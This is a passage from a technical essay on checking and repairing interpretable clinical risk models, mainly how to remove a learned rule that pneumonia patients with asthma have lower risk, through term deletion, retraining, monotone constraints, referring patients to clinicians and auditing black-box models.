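Deleting the rule returns the patient to the average risk.

Deleting one bar has a slightly different effect from deleting the whole term. If 10% of patients have asthma and their score is −0.20, centring gives the others a score of about +0.02. Setting only the asthma bar to zero, as in Wang and colleagues' scenario, leaves asthmatics about 0.02 points below other patients and slightly raises the average prediction. Setting both bars to zero removes the difference.

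### What deletion leaves in other terms

Deleting the asthma term removes only the part of the pattern that training assigned to that term. The pneumonia records also include chronic lung disease, wheezing and the patient's number of other diseases, which all overlap with asthma.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain have protective terms of their own. If a patient has these conditions as well as asthma, the edited model still predicts a risk below average:

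| Patient with an otherwise average risk | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma only | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Asthma and chronic lung disease | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain | at most 5.3% | at most 6.6% |

Some of the reduction in predicted risk for chronic lung disease may come from patients whose doctors recorded their asthma as chronic lung disease. The rest may come from something else, such as early treatment of other lung patients. Either way, an editor who wants to protect people with asthma has to examine this term too.

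The wheezing term could also contain part of the rule, since training tends to split an effect between correlated inputs. For example, if the wheezing term were −0.10, an asthmatic who wheezes would have a predicted risk of 10.0% after the asthma term was removed.

The number of diseases probably works in the opposite direction. In the 2015 model, patients with no illness other than pneumonia had a lower risk, and the risk rose slowly with the first few illnesses. If asthma counts as one of them, someone with asthma alone scores a little higher on this term than someone with no other illness. Suppose this difference adds 0.05 and the asthma term subtracts 0.25, for a total effect of −0.20. Deleting the asthma term would leave only the 0.05 increase, so asthma would slightly raise the predicted risk.

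Pair terms can also hold part of a flawed rule's effect. Caruana and colleagues printed five of the ten pair terms in their pneumonia model, and none of the five involved asthma. They did not name the other five, so one of those could, for example, still lower the predicted risk for asthma patients at some ages.

GAM Changer's list of related inputs could help an editor search for these leftovers, although its stated purpose is to show which groups an edit affects. For each input, the program compares how the selected patients and all patients are distributed across its values:

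distance = √ Σ (share of selected patients − share of all patients)²

If 60% of asthmatics wheeze but only 20% of all patients do, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57, and wheezing will appear near the top of the list. If 55% of asthmatics are women, compared with 50% of all patients, the distance is only 0.07. A rare illness that affects 6% of asthmatics and 1% of all patients also has a distance of 0.07, so an editor who read only the top of the list could miss it, even though it is six times as common among asthmatics.

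The list shows which inputs overlap with asthma, but not whether their terms contain the asthma rule. To find out, the editor could change the overlapping findings in asthmatic patients' records to values typical of people without asthma, and see how much the edited model's predicted risk changes. A large rise would mean that the overlapping terms still lower these patients' predicted risk. Even then, someone with medical knowledge would have to decide how much of the reduction was an effect of treatment.

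### Why zero is a choice

Deleting the asthma rule gives asthmatics the average score, which isn't based on any data about asthmatics treated at home. If asthma raises the untreated risk, as the project's doctors believed, the edited model still underestimates the danger of sending these patients home, though by less than before.

An editor could instead give asthma a positive score, but the hospital records do not show how large it should be. Doctors might agree that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and still disagree about whether its score should be 0.1 or 0.8. For an otherwise average patient, the predicted risk would be 11.9% with the lower score and 21.4% with the higher one. A score of zero is at least less likely to be mistaken for a precise estimate.

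Zero could also be too high, because part of the asthmatics' advantage may not depend on hospital care. In that case, deleting the rule would cause some unnecessary admissions, but these are usually less harmful than sending home someone who needs intensive care. Zero is therefore a better choice than the learned value for admission decisions, even though it may be wrong.

The same edit would be a mistake in a model meant to forecast deaths under current care, so anyone who makes the edit should record what the resulting model is for.

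### Why old test data cannot certify the edit

Developers normally check a change to a model by testing it on patients with known outcomes. This test gives the wrong answer for the asthma edit because the learned rule fits the outcomes in old hospital records.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. Log loss, a common measure, adds up −log(p) over all patients, where p is the probability the model gave to each patient's actual outcome. Lower totals are better. The table below applies log loss to 1,000 otherwise average asthmatics in hospital, where 89 die, and at home, where 200 die. The figure of 200 is invented, like the 20% untreated risk used earlier.

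| Risk the model gives each asthmatic | Total error in hospital | Total error at home |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% (rule kept) | 300 | 558 |
| 10.9% (rule deleted) | 302 | 536 |
| 20% (correct at home) | 347 | 500 |

The dangerous rule has the lowest error on the hospital records and the prediction that would be correct at home has the highest, but this order reverses for patients at home.

GAM Changer can show accuracy for asthmatics separately, but this would only make the apparent loss of accuracy easier to see. Wang and colleagues recognize that accuracy on training and test data matters less than how an edited model performs in its intended use. They treat the accuracy display as a warning against accidental damage, such as an edit that ruins predictions for a whole subgroup, and it is useful for that. But in both medical examples they ran it on training patients, whose outcomes had already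 shaped the model's curves, so it could not show how the edits would perform on new patients, even those receiving the same care.

New hospital data would be a fair test of edits that remove noise. Wang and colleagues argued that levelling the age curve above 100 would probably make the model more accurate on new patients, because that part of the curve was based on so few people. They did not test this, but anyone with enough new records could. If the drop in risk did not reappear in those records, the edit would make the model more accurate. The asthma pattern would probably reappear, so new hospital records could not settle whether to edit it.

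A trial could test the asthma edit directly, but the edit would not change the admission decision for most pneumonia patients. Suppose it changes the decision for one patient in 200, and that admission lowers these patients' risk of death from 5% to 1%. The overall death rate would then fall by only 0.02 percentage points, and detecting that difference would require almost 40 million patients in each group. A trial limited to patients whose decision changes would need only about 300 in each group, though researchers would have to screen roughly 120,000 pneumonia patients to find them. Such a trial would also face Cooper and colleagues' ethical objection to randomly assigning patients to hospital or home.

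Hospitals could more easily collect indirect evidence by comparing how quickly asthmatics and other patients received treatment, or by following asthmatics whom doctors had already decided to treat at home. Doctors choose milder cases for home treatment, which would weaken this evidence, but it could still help show whether zero was too low or too high for the asthma term.

### Tools that keep edits close to the data

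Some researchers have tried to prevent harmful edits by limiting how much accuracy an edit can cost. Zhong and colleagues point out that GAM Changer gives no guarantee that an edited model will still perform well. Their alternative uses the Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models. If a user's edit falls outside the set, the program finds the nearest model inside it:

minimize ‖ω − ω_req‖², subject to (ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

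Here ω_req contains the step heights the user asked for, ω_c is the centre of the set, and Q describes its shape. In a diabetes model, for example, risk jumped at a blood pressure of about 60. When a user asked for a curve without the jump, the request fell outside the set, so the program returned a curve with a smaller jump. The calculation took about two milliseconds.

This is a sensible safeguard against careless edits to a curve that the data support. For the asthma rule, it could block the correct repair, because it protects accuracy on the old records and those records are the source of the problem. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are asthmatic and the model's total error is 2,600, so a limit of 1% allows an increase of 26. Deleting the asthma term adds only about 2, which is within the limit. Giving asthmatics their home risk of 20% adds about 46, so the program would move the edit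 partly back towards the dangerous value.

Software that suggests edits can have the same weakness. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system in which people write decision rules and an AI assistant improves them. One participant's first rule was correct 66.0% of the time. The assistant made four changes that raised the rule's accuracy to 71.8%, and further rounds raised it to 73.8%. Such help is useful when the data represent the decision people want to make. But if a doctor had deleted the asthma rule, an assistant that optimized only for accuracy on hospital records could put it back.

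### Seven data scientists try the program

Wang and colleagues also studied how data scientists would use GAM Changer. They recruited seven volunteers through a notice on InterpretML's issue tracker. All seven built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. After an eight-minute tutorial, they followed a list of suggested tasks to edit a model that predicted whether people would repay loans.

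On average, participants rated the program 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.9 for ease of understanding. All of them gave top scores to the delete and monotone operations and to how much they enjoyed using the program. These ratings suggest that people who already use GAMs can learn the program quickly. They don't show that the edits were good, because the study did not measure whether anyone made a model better or worse. The volunteers were also few and probably more interested in editing than most data scientists.

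The interviews better explain why people want such a tool. All seven interviewees had seen patterns in their own models that made no sense to them, and most already dealt with these indirectly. One removed inputs after consulting subject experts. Another trained many models with different settings and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. Two in finance had to remove strange patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to loan applicants. These methods also change a model to suit human expectations, but they can leave less of a record than an edit in GAM Changer.

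The participants disagreed about when an edit was justified. In the loan model, people with almost no debt appeared slightly less likely to repay than people with a little more. One suggested task was to raise the score for people with little debt. Five participants thought the learned pattern made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the score anyway, one to make the curve consistent and the other because the model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first, and another kept the trend but smoothed out its small bumps.

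The people editing the lending model all saw the same curve, so their differences came from their beliefs about lending and about what a model should do. The clinical team in Münster expected similar differences between auditors. An edited model should therefore be seen partly as the work of its editors.

### Can a record of edits prevent misuse?

One participant worried that the freedom to edit a model would be easy to abuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns. The developers respond that GAM Changer shows the effects of each edit, records it and lets people reverse it.

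Editing can be misused, because the program cannot distinguish a doctor who removes a dangerous rule from a manager who lowers the predicted risk of patients whose care is expensive. Both can select a bar, move it and write a plausible note. The accuracy display isn't a reliable way to tell their edits apart, since a good edit can lower accuracy and a harmful one may barely change it. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot guarantee to stop users from adding bias or deliberately manipulating predictions, and they call for research on how to audit and regulate editing.

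The record still protects against bad edits if someone other than the editor reads it. A reviewer can see that the asthma score went from −0.2 to 0, read the reason and ask for evidence. One participant wanted to use the record for this purpose when preparing documents for the company's auditors. The record is a much weaker protection without an independent reader, because the person who made a bad edit can also confirm it and save the model.

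Being able to undo an edit is useful when someone notices a mistake before the hospital uses the model. After that, restoring the old curve corrects future predictions but doesn't help a patient the hospital has already sent home.

The objection about objectivity is less convincing. A data scientist who retrains a model until its curves look right is also using personal judgement, and the final model may not show how many others they rejected. Leaving the asthma rule unedited would also be a choice. A recorded edit is easier for an outsider to challenge than either of these, provided that the hospital gives someone that job.

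## When is it better to retrain, constrain or fence off the model?

A hospital that does not want to edit the asthma term by hand can retrain the model on different data or restrict what it may learn in training. It can also fence off asthmatics by keeping the model but leaving their admission to a clinician. Retraining and constraints usually give asthmatics about the average score, as deleting the term does, and some versions of these methods let part of the rule return through other inputs. Fencing off avoids guessing how much risk asthmatics would face at home, but it protects only the patients someone already knows the model misjudges.

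### Dropping the asthma input

If the developers drop the asthma input and retrain, the model no longer has an asthma term that can lower a patient's predicted risk. But as the earlier wheezing example showed, it can still learn part of the effect from proxies, which are inputs that carry much of the same information. In the pneumonia records, chronic lung disease and stridor (a harsh sound from a narrowed airway) could also be proxies for asthma.

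The more closely a proxy follows asthma, the more of the asthma effect the retrained model recovers. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, 60% of them wheeze, and 20% of all patients wheeze. Then 30% of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If wheezing has no effect of its own and the asthma term was −0.22, the retrained model will give wheezing a score of about −0.22 × (0.30 − 0.05) = −0.055. Asthmatics who wheeze still get a quarter of the old reduction, and patients who wheeze for other reasons now get it too. If the records instead listed inhalers, used by 95% of asthmatics and 1% of other patients, the inhaler term would be about −0.20, or nine tenths of the original effect.

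*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) compared dropping an input before training with removing its effect afterwards. In a simulation, salary rose by one unit for each weekly working hour, and men received 20 units more than women for the same hours. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30. The full model predicted a gap of 29.79 units between men and women. Dropping sex and retraining left the gap at 29.79, because working hours acted as a proxy for sex. Keeping sex in training and deleting its terms afterwards reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that came from working hours. The two methods differed much less on real census data, where the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.07 with retraining and to 0.05 with deletion.

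Dropping the proxy as well may not solve the problem. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an income model that was trained without marital status but still contained a strong proxy for it, based on relationship status. It warns that retraining a model without one proxy can produce another from the remaining inputs. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a small mathematical example in which removing one misleading input raises the weight of another from 2/3 to 1.

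Deleting more inputs also discards useful information. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) removed important inputs that were highly correlated with protected characteristics such as race. The models became less accurate, and their accuracy varied as much as before. In the pneumonia model, dropping chronic lung disease and wheezing would remove two findings that doctors use to judge how ill a patient is.

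A gentler method adjusts the proxy instead of dropping it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tests whether an input works as a proxy, then alters its values to weaken the connection. In experiments with an artificial input that added 0.042 to 0.051 to the AUC, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of that gain. But the paper also shows that two inputs can each pass the test alone and still form a proxy together, so a hospital would have to check combinations too.

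Dropping the input also leaves the model unable to identify asthmatics, so nobody reading the plots could see how it treats them or correct their score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises developers to keep potentially offending inputs in training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and delete or edit the terms afterwards. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) had reached a similar position in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, which proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than an outright ban on the contentious variables would.

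### Leaving asthmatics out or relabeling them

Caruana and colleagues mention two other ways to retrain that keep the model's inputs but change the patient records used for training. The developers could leave asthmatics out of the training data or change every asthmatic's recorded outcome to death.

Removing asthmatics from the training data deals with proxies better than removing asthma as an input. In the wheezing example, wheezing would then get its correct score of zero. The developers would lose a tenth of their data, which matters little with nearly 10,000 training patients. But any asthmatics whose notes did not mention the condition would stay in the data, so the model would still learn a weak version of the rule.

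The resulting model has learned nothing about asthmatics. If a hospital used it on them, it would give each of them the risk of a patient without asthma who had the same other findings. Deletion gives roughly the same prediction, which could be just as wrong for asthmatics at home. Some findings may also mean different things in the two groups. Wheezing might point to heart failure in a patient without asthma but be normal in an asthmatic.

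Relabeling every asthmatic in the training data as having died causes the opposite error. The model will predict a risk of death near 100% for asthmatics, and the hospital will admit them all. Caruana and colleagues note that this confuses care with death. The predictions also can no longer be used as probabilities. If 10% of patients have asthma, the average predicted risk of death rises from about 11% to about 20%. A hospital that wants to admit every asthmatic can do so with a written instruction, without changing the data.

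### Adding a record of the care received

A more ambitious repair is to retrain the model with the information it lacked. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest adding an input for whether a pulmonologist (a lung specialist) had recently seen the patient. They expect the retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. They did not test this, and the pneumonia data contain no such input.

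A visit to a specialist happens before the admission decision, so the hospital would know what to enter. But the model might then link asthma to higher risk and a specialist visit to lower risk, so an asthmatic who had seen a specialist could still get a low score, as under the old rule. That score would be right if earlier care protects the patient, as the influenza studies suggest it might, and wrong if the protection comes from treatment in hospital.

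Recording the hospital treatment itself raises the question of what to enter for a patient who has not had it yet. The invented hospitals from earlier, which gave intensive care to 90% of asthmatics and 50% of other patients, show how much depends on the answer. Suppose a retrained model includes intensive care and its interaction with asthma:

| Value entered for intensive care | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma |
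|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | 15% |
| Yes | 6% | 8% |
| Each group's usual chance of getting it | 7.4% | 11.5% |

For a decision about sending someone home, the right entry for intensive care is "no", because the patient will not get it there. Entering each group's usual chance of intensive care instead restores the dangerous rule exactly. Software that fills in missing values from similar patients could do this unnoticed.

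Even with the right entry, the model gives a wrong answer if doctors chose patients for intensive care based on something missing from the records. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 asthmatics, 200 have severe pneumonia and 800 have mild pneumonia, but nobody recorded the severity. Intensive care halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors send 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones to intensive care.

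| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received intensive care | 260 | 37.6 | 14.5% |
| Did not receive it | 740 | 36.8 | 5.0% |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 74.4 | 7.4% |
| All, if none had received it | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% |

A model with intensive care as an input would associate it with nearly triple the risk of death. For asthmatics entered as not receiving intensive care, it would predict a 5.0% risk, when their true risk without that care is 11.2%. The original model's prediction of 7.4% was closer. Adding a care variable can therefore increase the error unless the records also explain why doctors chose the treatment.

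The timing of the treatment matters too. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, left out the number of treatment doses from a model of bladder cancer recurrence. A patient whose cancer returned early would have had fewer doses, so the input would have revealed the outcome. Admission to intensive care is a similarly weak input if doctors move patients there because they are already dying.

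### Forcing the risk to rise during training

Some flaws call for a monotone constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increases. The surgical infection model of Twick and colleagues used only inputs that doctors already accepted as risk factors, yet its predicted risk fell for smokers and for patients with a body mass index above about 30. The researchers traced the body mass index pattern to weight-loss operations, which made up 85% of the operations on overweight patients and seldom led to infection, but they could not explain the smoking pattern. A monotone constraint would have ruled out both patterns.

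In models built from small trees, the program can enforce the constraint at each split. If risk must rise with an input, the program rejects any split that would give patients above the cutoff a lower score than those below it. Asthma has only one possible split, between "no" and "yes". In the pneumonia data, that split would give patients with asthma the lower score, so the program would keep rejecting it and the asthma term would stay at zero rather than become positive. For a yes-or-no input, a constraint that conflicts with the data therefore has the same effect as dropping the input, and the model can still learn part of the rule through wheezing.

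Abbas and colleagues saw a similar effect in bladder cancer. Among 435 patients in a British trial, the cancer returned in 45.1% of those with the earliest stage, Ta, but only 28.4% of those with the more advanced stage T1. An ordinary boosted-tree model learned this reversal. To detect it, the researchers made one finding worse in each patient's data, kept the rest unchanged, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of the tests for stage and 90.2% of those for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

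Abbas and colleagues then retrained the model with constraints on seven inputs. After that, no test could fail, and the AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.723. But the model did not learn that a worse stage means more risk. Stage became the 17th most important of 18 inputs, and carcinoma in situ the 18th. They say the constraint "silences" these inputs and argue that no stage effect is safer than a reversed one.

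A less favourable reading of the unchanged AUC is that the model made up for the lost inputs with the eleven unconstrained ones, which included whether a patient had received an initial course of treatment. If doctors treated advanced cancers more aggressively, that input could preserve part of the reversal. The researchers excluded combined scores that included stage or carcinoma in situ to guard against this, but changing one finding at a time cannot reveal a proxy. They think treatment probably caused the original pattern, though the trial data could not show it.

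Constraints also caused little loss of accuracy in another study. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians how each finding should affect ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. They used the answers to constrain nine inputs in a model built from the records of 85,432 patients. The AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. In repeated trials, the constraints improved accuracy only with training sets of 100 or 200 patients.

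That is what we would expect if many of the violations are noise. Simulations in *Monotone function estimation in the presence of extreme data coarsening* (2019) found that when the true relationship runs in one direction, a constraint removes accidental dips and adds a little accuracy. In the bladder cancer data, more tumours went with more recurrence, as doctors expect, yet the unconstrained model still predicted lower risk for more tumours in 19.7% of the tests of that input. A constraint suits this kind of error because it agrees with both the records and medical knowledge.

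When treatment causes the pattern, however, a constraint overrules what the records show. The original model in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) rated intensive-care patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest level of unconsciousness, as less likely to die than those with a score of 6. The paper calls this a realistic reflection of the data that contradicts medical knowledge, and its constrained model rules the pattern out. Sedation might explain the pattern, since a sedated patient can score 3 without a brain injury. If so, a separate input for sedation would be more informative than the constraint.

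### Smoothing the curve afterwards

A developer can instead train the model without the constraint and make the curve monotone afterward. InterpretML's documentation generally recommends this for the EBM, because a constraint applied to one input during training may lead the program to compensate through a correlated input, which can hide the violation.

The recommendation followed a long public discussion. In *Monotone models*, Garve asked the developers to add constraints to training and argued that changing a finished model only alters what it reports. The developers replied that if two inputs are identical and only one is constrained, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. The model then appears monotone, but its predictions are not. They agreed that constraints during training are better when every input must be monotone, because no unconstrained input can then compensate.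 Otherwise, they advise using training constraints only for investigation or when the true relationship certainly runs in one direction, as in some physical systems.

For the asthma rule, it works better to correct the model after training. Forcing the asthma term to rise replaces the scores for asthmatics and other patients with their weighted average, which is zero, so the effect is the same as deleting the term. The wheezing term doesn't change, because the model isn't retrained.

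The user still has to choose the direction, because the automatic setting in InterpretML's function infers it from the data and would preserve a curve that mostly runs the wrong way. The function also does not change pair terms, and the documentation advises excluding any pair that contains an input whose total effect must be monotone. Caruana warns in his 2017 slides that if a developer retrains with a smoother single curve, training will move the lost detail into the pair terms unless they are restricted too.

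### Findings that are dangerous at both ends

Many findings should not have a monotone curve. In the pneumonia model, risk is high at both very slow and very fast heart rates. It is also somewhat raised at body temperatures below 36 °C and greatly raised in high fever.

Forcing predicted risk to rise with temperature would create a new dangerous rule. Suppose 5% of patients are cold and have a score of +0.20, 90% are in the middle range with −0.05, and 5% have a high fever with +0.80. The smoothing program would merge the first two groups and give both about −0.04. An otherwise average cold patient's predicted risk would fall from 11.9% to 9.6%, although a low temperature is a warning sign in pneumonia. It would be better to find the safest temperature range and make risk rise on each side of it. InterpretML's developers outlined the reverse of this method for curves with a single peak.

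A combination of findings can also reverse the usual relationship between a factor and risk. Caruana and colleagues found that predicted risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk. They suggest that these young patients had childhood cancers that doctors had not been able to cure. A strict rule that risk must rise with age would understate the danger to young people with cancer.

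### What it costs to refer asthmatics

A hospital can avoid estimating the risk asthmatics would face at home by not using the model for them. The software checks whether the patient has asthma and, if so, leaves the decision to a clinician. The clinician should not see the model's score, since a low one could influence their judgement.

The benefit lost by fencing off the model depends on how many patients are excluded and how much the model would have helped them. Suppose 10,000 people have pneumonia, 1,000 with asthma and 9,000 without. Doctors alone would treat 20% of each group at home, and with the model they would treat 30%.

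| Policy | Asthmatics treated at home | Others treated at home | Admissions avoided, compared with doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for everyone | 300 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Clinicians decide for asthmatics | 200 | 2,700 | 900 |
| Hospital admits all asthmatics | 0 | 2,700 | 700 |

Referring 10% of patients loses 10% of the model's benefit, so 100 more asthmatics are admitted. At the $7,096 per admission that Cooper and colleagues used in 2005, this costs about $710,000 in 1994 dollars. If their risk of death is 3% at home and 1% in hospital, the fence prevents two deaths.

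The last row shows the effect of setting a floor, or minimum, on the predicted risk for asthmatics. If the hospital sends home patients whose predicted risk is below 1%, then with a floor of 1% it would admit every asthmatic, including the 200 whom doctors would have treated at home. A floor of 0.5% would change no admissions. Floors are more useful where a score sets a patient's place in a queue. The American liver transplant system ranks most patients by the MELD score, which uses blood tests to predict death without a transplant. The score understates the urgency of some patients with liver cancer, so the system has a rule that gives those who qualify a higher score.

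The weakest way to fence off a model is to say in its instructions that it is not for asthmatics, because this works only if people read and follow them. Such exclusions are common. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells doctors not to use a cardiovascular risk calculator for people with type 1 diabetes or inherited high cholesterol, who are already at high risk. It also warns that the calculators may underestimate risk in people who take medicines for their risk factors, as the model did for asthmatics. The Tübingen team also fenced off its model by limiting it to patients whom doctors already consider testing.

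A fence refers more patients as it covers more conditions. If 10% of patients have asthma, 20% have chronic lung disease and 15% have a history of chest pain, and the conditions occur independently, a fence around all three refers 39% of patients. For some flaws, a fence is impractical. The pneumonia model has no sound basis for scoring heart rates between 40 and 120, but a hospital that records actual heart rates would have to exclude most of its patients to fence off that range. Recoding the normal rates and retraining the model makes more sense in that case.

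### Models that learn when to defer

Instead of naming the excluded patients, developers can train a system to decide when to hand a case to a clinician. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) described one version in *Predict Responsibly*. Their system takes account of how accurate the human decision-maker is for each kind of case. In simplified form, it refers a patient if

model's expected error > clinician's expected error + cost of referral

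A system that learns whether to trust the model or a doctor can work well where the recorded outcome is the right standard, as in reading scans for cancers that a biopsy later confirms. It fails with the asthma rule because the model's low risk prediction for asthmatics is accurate in hospital records, while a doctor who considers their risk at home appears to overestimate it. The system would therefore learn to trust the model for asthmatics, even though they need the doctor's judgment.

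Referring patients when the model is uncertain fails too, because the low death rate among asthmatics was a consistent pattern in the data.

Someone has to decide which patients to fence off from the model, and can do so only for flaws they know about. If the 1990s team had fenced off patients with asthma and used the neural network for everyone else, patients with a history of chest pain would still have been exposed to another rule that Caruana believes the network had learned, which lowered their predicted risk. If patients with a predicted risk below 1% were sent home, a chest-pain rule as strong as the one in the later analysis would mean sending home patients whose other findings give a risk of up to about 1.4%.

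### Regulatory review of a changed model

A repair can also require official review. In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared medical device must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. The FDA can also authorize a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

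Such a plan could cover routine retraining. But if a retrained pneumonia model only had to match the old AUC on recent inpatients, a version that had relearned the asthma rule would pass, so the plan would also have to require checking the asthma term and its proxies.

Regulators rely partly on disclosure to fence off a model. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to state its intended purpose, the patients it is for, any contraindications and the remaining risks. A manufacturer that knows its model misjudges patients with asthma would have to tell users. A block in the software is safer, because a busy doctor could still enter these patients' details despite a warning.

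### Choosing a remedy by the cause of the flaw

The best remedy depends on why the curve is wrong and on what else the hospital knows.

| Cause of the flaw | Remedy to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients or random noise | Smooth the curve, or constrain it in training | Confidence about the direction of the risk |
| Missing or miscoded values | Correct the codes and retrain | Records that separate normal from missing |
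| Treatment, with good records of who got it and why | Retrain with the treatment as an input | Data on severity, and a stated treatment to predict for |
| Treatment, without such records | Refer the affected patients | A reliable way to identify them, and clinicians with time |
| Unknown | Refer the affected patients while someone investigates | A small enough group |

Asthma in the pneumonia data belongs in the fourth row. In the repair that needs the fewest guesses, the developers first train on everyone and read the plots to find the flaws. They then retrain without the asthmatics, which keeps the pattern out of the wheezing and lung disease terms, and someone must read the new plots. The hospital refers every asthmatic to a clinician.

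Fencing off patients with asthma depends on the hospital recording asthma reliably. If it often fails to, the model will assess some asthmatics as patients without asthma. If the audit keeps finding conditions that need a fence, the referrals will eventually outweigh the model's benefit, and the hospital would do better without it.

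## Could a black-box model have been checked and repaired as well?

Most of these remedies do not need a readable model. The 1990s team could have retrained its neural network without asthmatics or avoided using it on them, and Caruana and colleagues concede that the asthma problem was solvable. A hospital could correct a network without examining its internals, by adding 0.22 to the score of every patient with asthma. A GAM's plot shows how large that correction should be, but with a network someone has to estimate it, and it may differ from one asthmatic to the next. The team gave up the network because of flaws they had not found, so a black box is a real alternative only if people can find such flaws in it.

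### What one model reveals about another

The team inferred the network's flaw from a different model, the rule learner. The inference is sound if the network's predictions are well calibrated for asthmatics. For example, if a test set includes 1,000 asthmatics whose other findings suggest 109 deaths, but only 89 die, a network that predicts about 89 deaths rather than 109 has learned that asthmatics die less often than their other findings suggest, however it works inside.

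Training pushes a model towards the first result. In a logistic regression with asthma as an input, standard fitting without penalties guarantees that

Σ (outcome − predicted risk) = 0, summed over the training patients with asthma

so the forecast deaths equal the actual ones. A neural network usually comes close to this for large groups. But developers often stop training early or penalize large weights to avoid fitting noise, and a weak pattern in a small group can then disappear. The network had probably learned the asthma pattern, but only its predictions for asthmatics could have confirmed this.

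The inference also requires both models to have learned from similar patients. The network with the AUC of 0.86 was trained on the PORT cohort, but the asthma rule more likely came from the 14,199 inpatients, so the inference is weaker for that network than for one trained on the inpatient records.

The absence of a rule from the readable model shows much less, since the rule learner produced no rule about chest pain even though the pattern was in the data. Not every detail of a readable model carries over to other models, either. Caruana and colleagues assumed that boosted trees have jumps in risk like those in their own model's age curve, but they did not check. The evidence is better for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain, because Lengerich and colleagues later found those effects in every type of model they tried.

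A hospital could still train an EBM alongside its black box and use the EBM's plots to decide what to test. If the EBM's curve for chest pain looked wrong, the hospital would check the black box's risk predictions for patients with chest pain.

### Entering asthma in every record

Partial dependence is a simple way to run such a test. The auditor gives one input the same value v in every patient's record, leaves the other findings alone and averages the model's scores F:

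PD(v) = (1/n) Σ F(v, other findings of patient i)

For asthma, this means entering "yes" for every patient, then "no", and comparing the average predictions. If the network had learned a rule as strong as the one in the inpatient data, the "yes" average would be about 0.22 lower. The calculation needs only predictions, so the 1990s team could have done it. Nobody appears to have published the result for the pneumonia network.

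A plot of a feature's average effect can hide a dangerous rule. Suppose asthma lowers the risk score by 0.6 for the third of patients who are under 60 and raises it by 0.3 for the rest. The two effects cancel, so the plot shows no effect, even though the younger asthmatics are in danger. Plotting each patient's change separately would reveal the problem.

The method also creates patients who cannot exist. The pneumonia records include the number of diseases each patient has besides pneumonia, so changing asthma to "yes" without changing that number might produce a patient with asthma and a disease count of zero. The network's training data included no such patient, so its score for one may mean little.

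A larger difficulty is knowing when the audit of a black-box model is complete. A neural network can learn a rule about any of the 46 inputs, any of their 1,035 pairs or any of their 15,180 groups of three. The 2015 GA2M has only 56 terms, so a reader may misunderstand some of them but can still know when the audit has covered the whole model.

### What SHAP would show

SHAP divides a patient's score among their findings. It reveals the findings one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and it acts independently of the other findings. If a rule lowers asthmatics' scores by 0.22, asthma contributes about −0.20 to each asthmatic's score and +0.02 to everyone else's. A plot of these contributions would show the rule.

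The usual summary chart could hide the asthma rule because it ranks inputs by the average size of their contributions. Asthma would score 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.04. A harmless input that separates two equal halves of the patients by 0.2 points would rank higher, with a score of 0.10. The chart also ignores the direction of contributions, so the bar for asthma would not show whether asthma raised or lowered risk.

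Correlated inputs make SHAP's results harder to interpret. Suppose all asthmatics use inhalers, nobody else does, and the network responds only to inhalers. One version of SHAP assigns the whole effect to inhalers, which correctly describes the network's calculation. Another version estimates unknown findings from patients who share the known ones, and it divides the effect equally between inhalers and asthma. That version is more likely to alert a doctor that asthmatics get low scores, but it could mislead whoever repairs the network, because deleting asthma from this network's inputs would not change its scores.

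### Training a GAM to imitate the network

An auditor can also train a GAM to reproduce the network's scores instead of the patients' outcomes:

minimize Σ (network's score − GAM's score)²

If the network consistently gives asthmatics lower scores, a GAM trained to imitate it should show this in its term for asthma or its terms for proxies for asthma. The auditor can read all of that GAM's curves and compare them with those of a GAM trained directly on the deaths.

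A GAM that closely imitates the network can still omit a dangerous rule. Suppose the network lowers the score by 2 points for patients with a particular combination of three findings, and one patient in 200 has it. If the network's scores have a variance of 1 across all patients, this rule accounts for about 0.02 of that variance. A GAM that reproduced 95% of the variance could miss two such rules completely.

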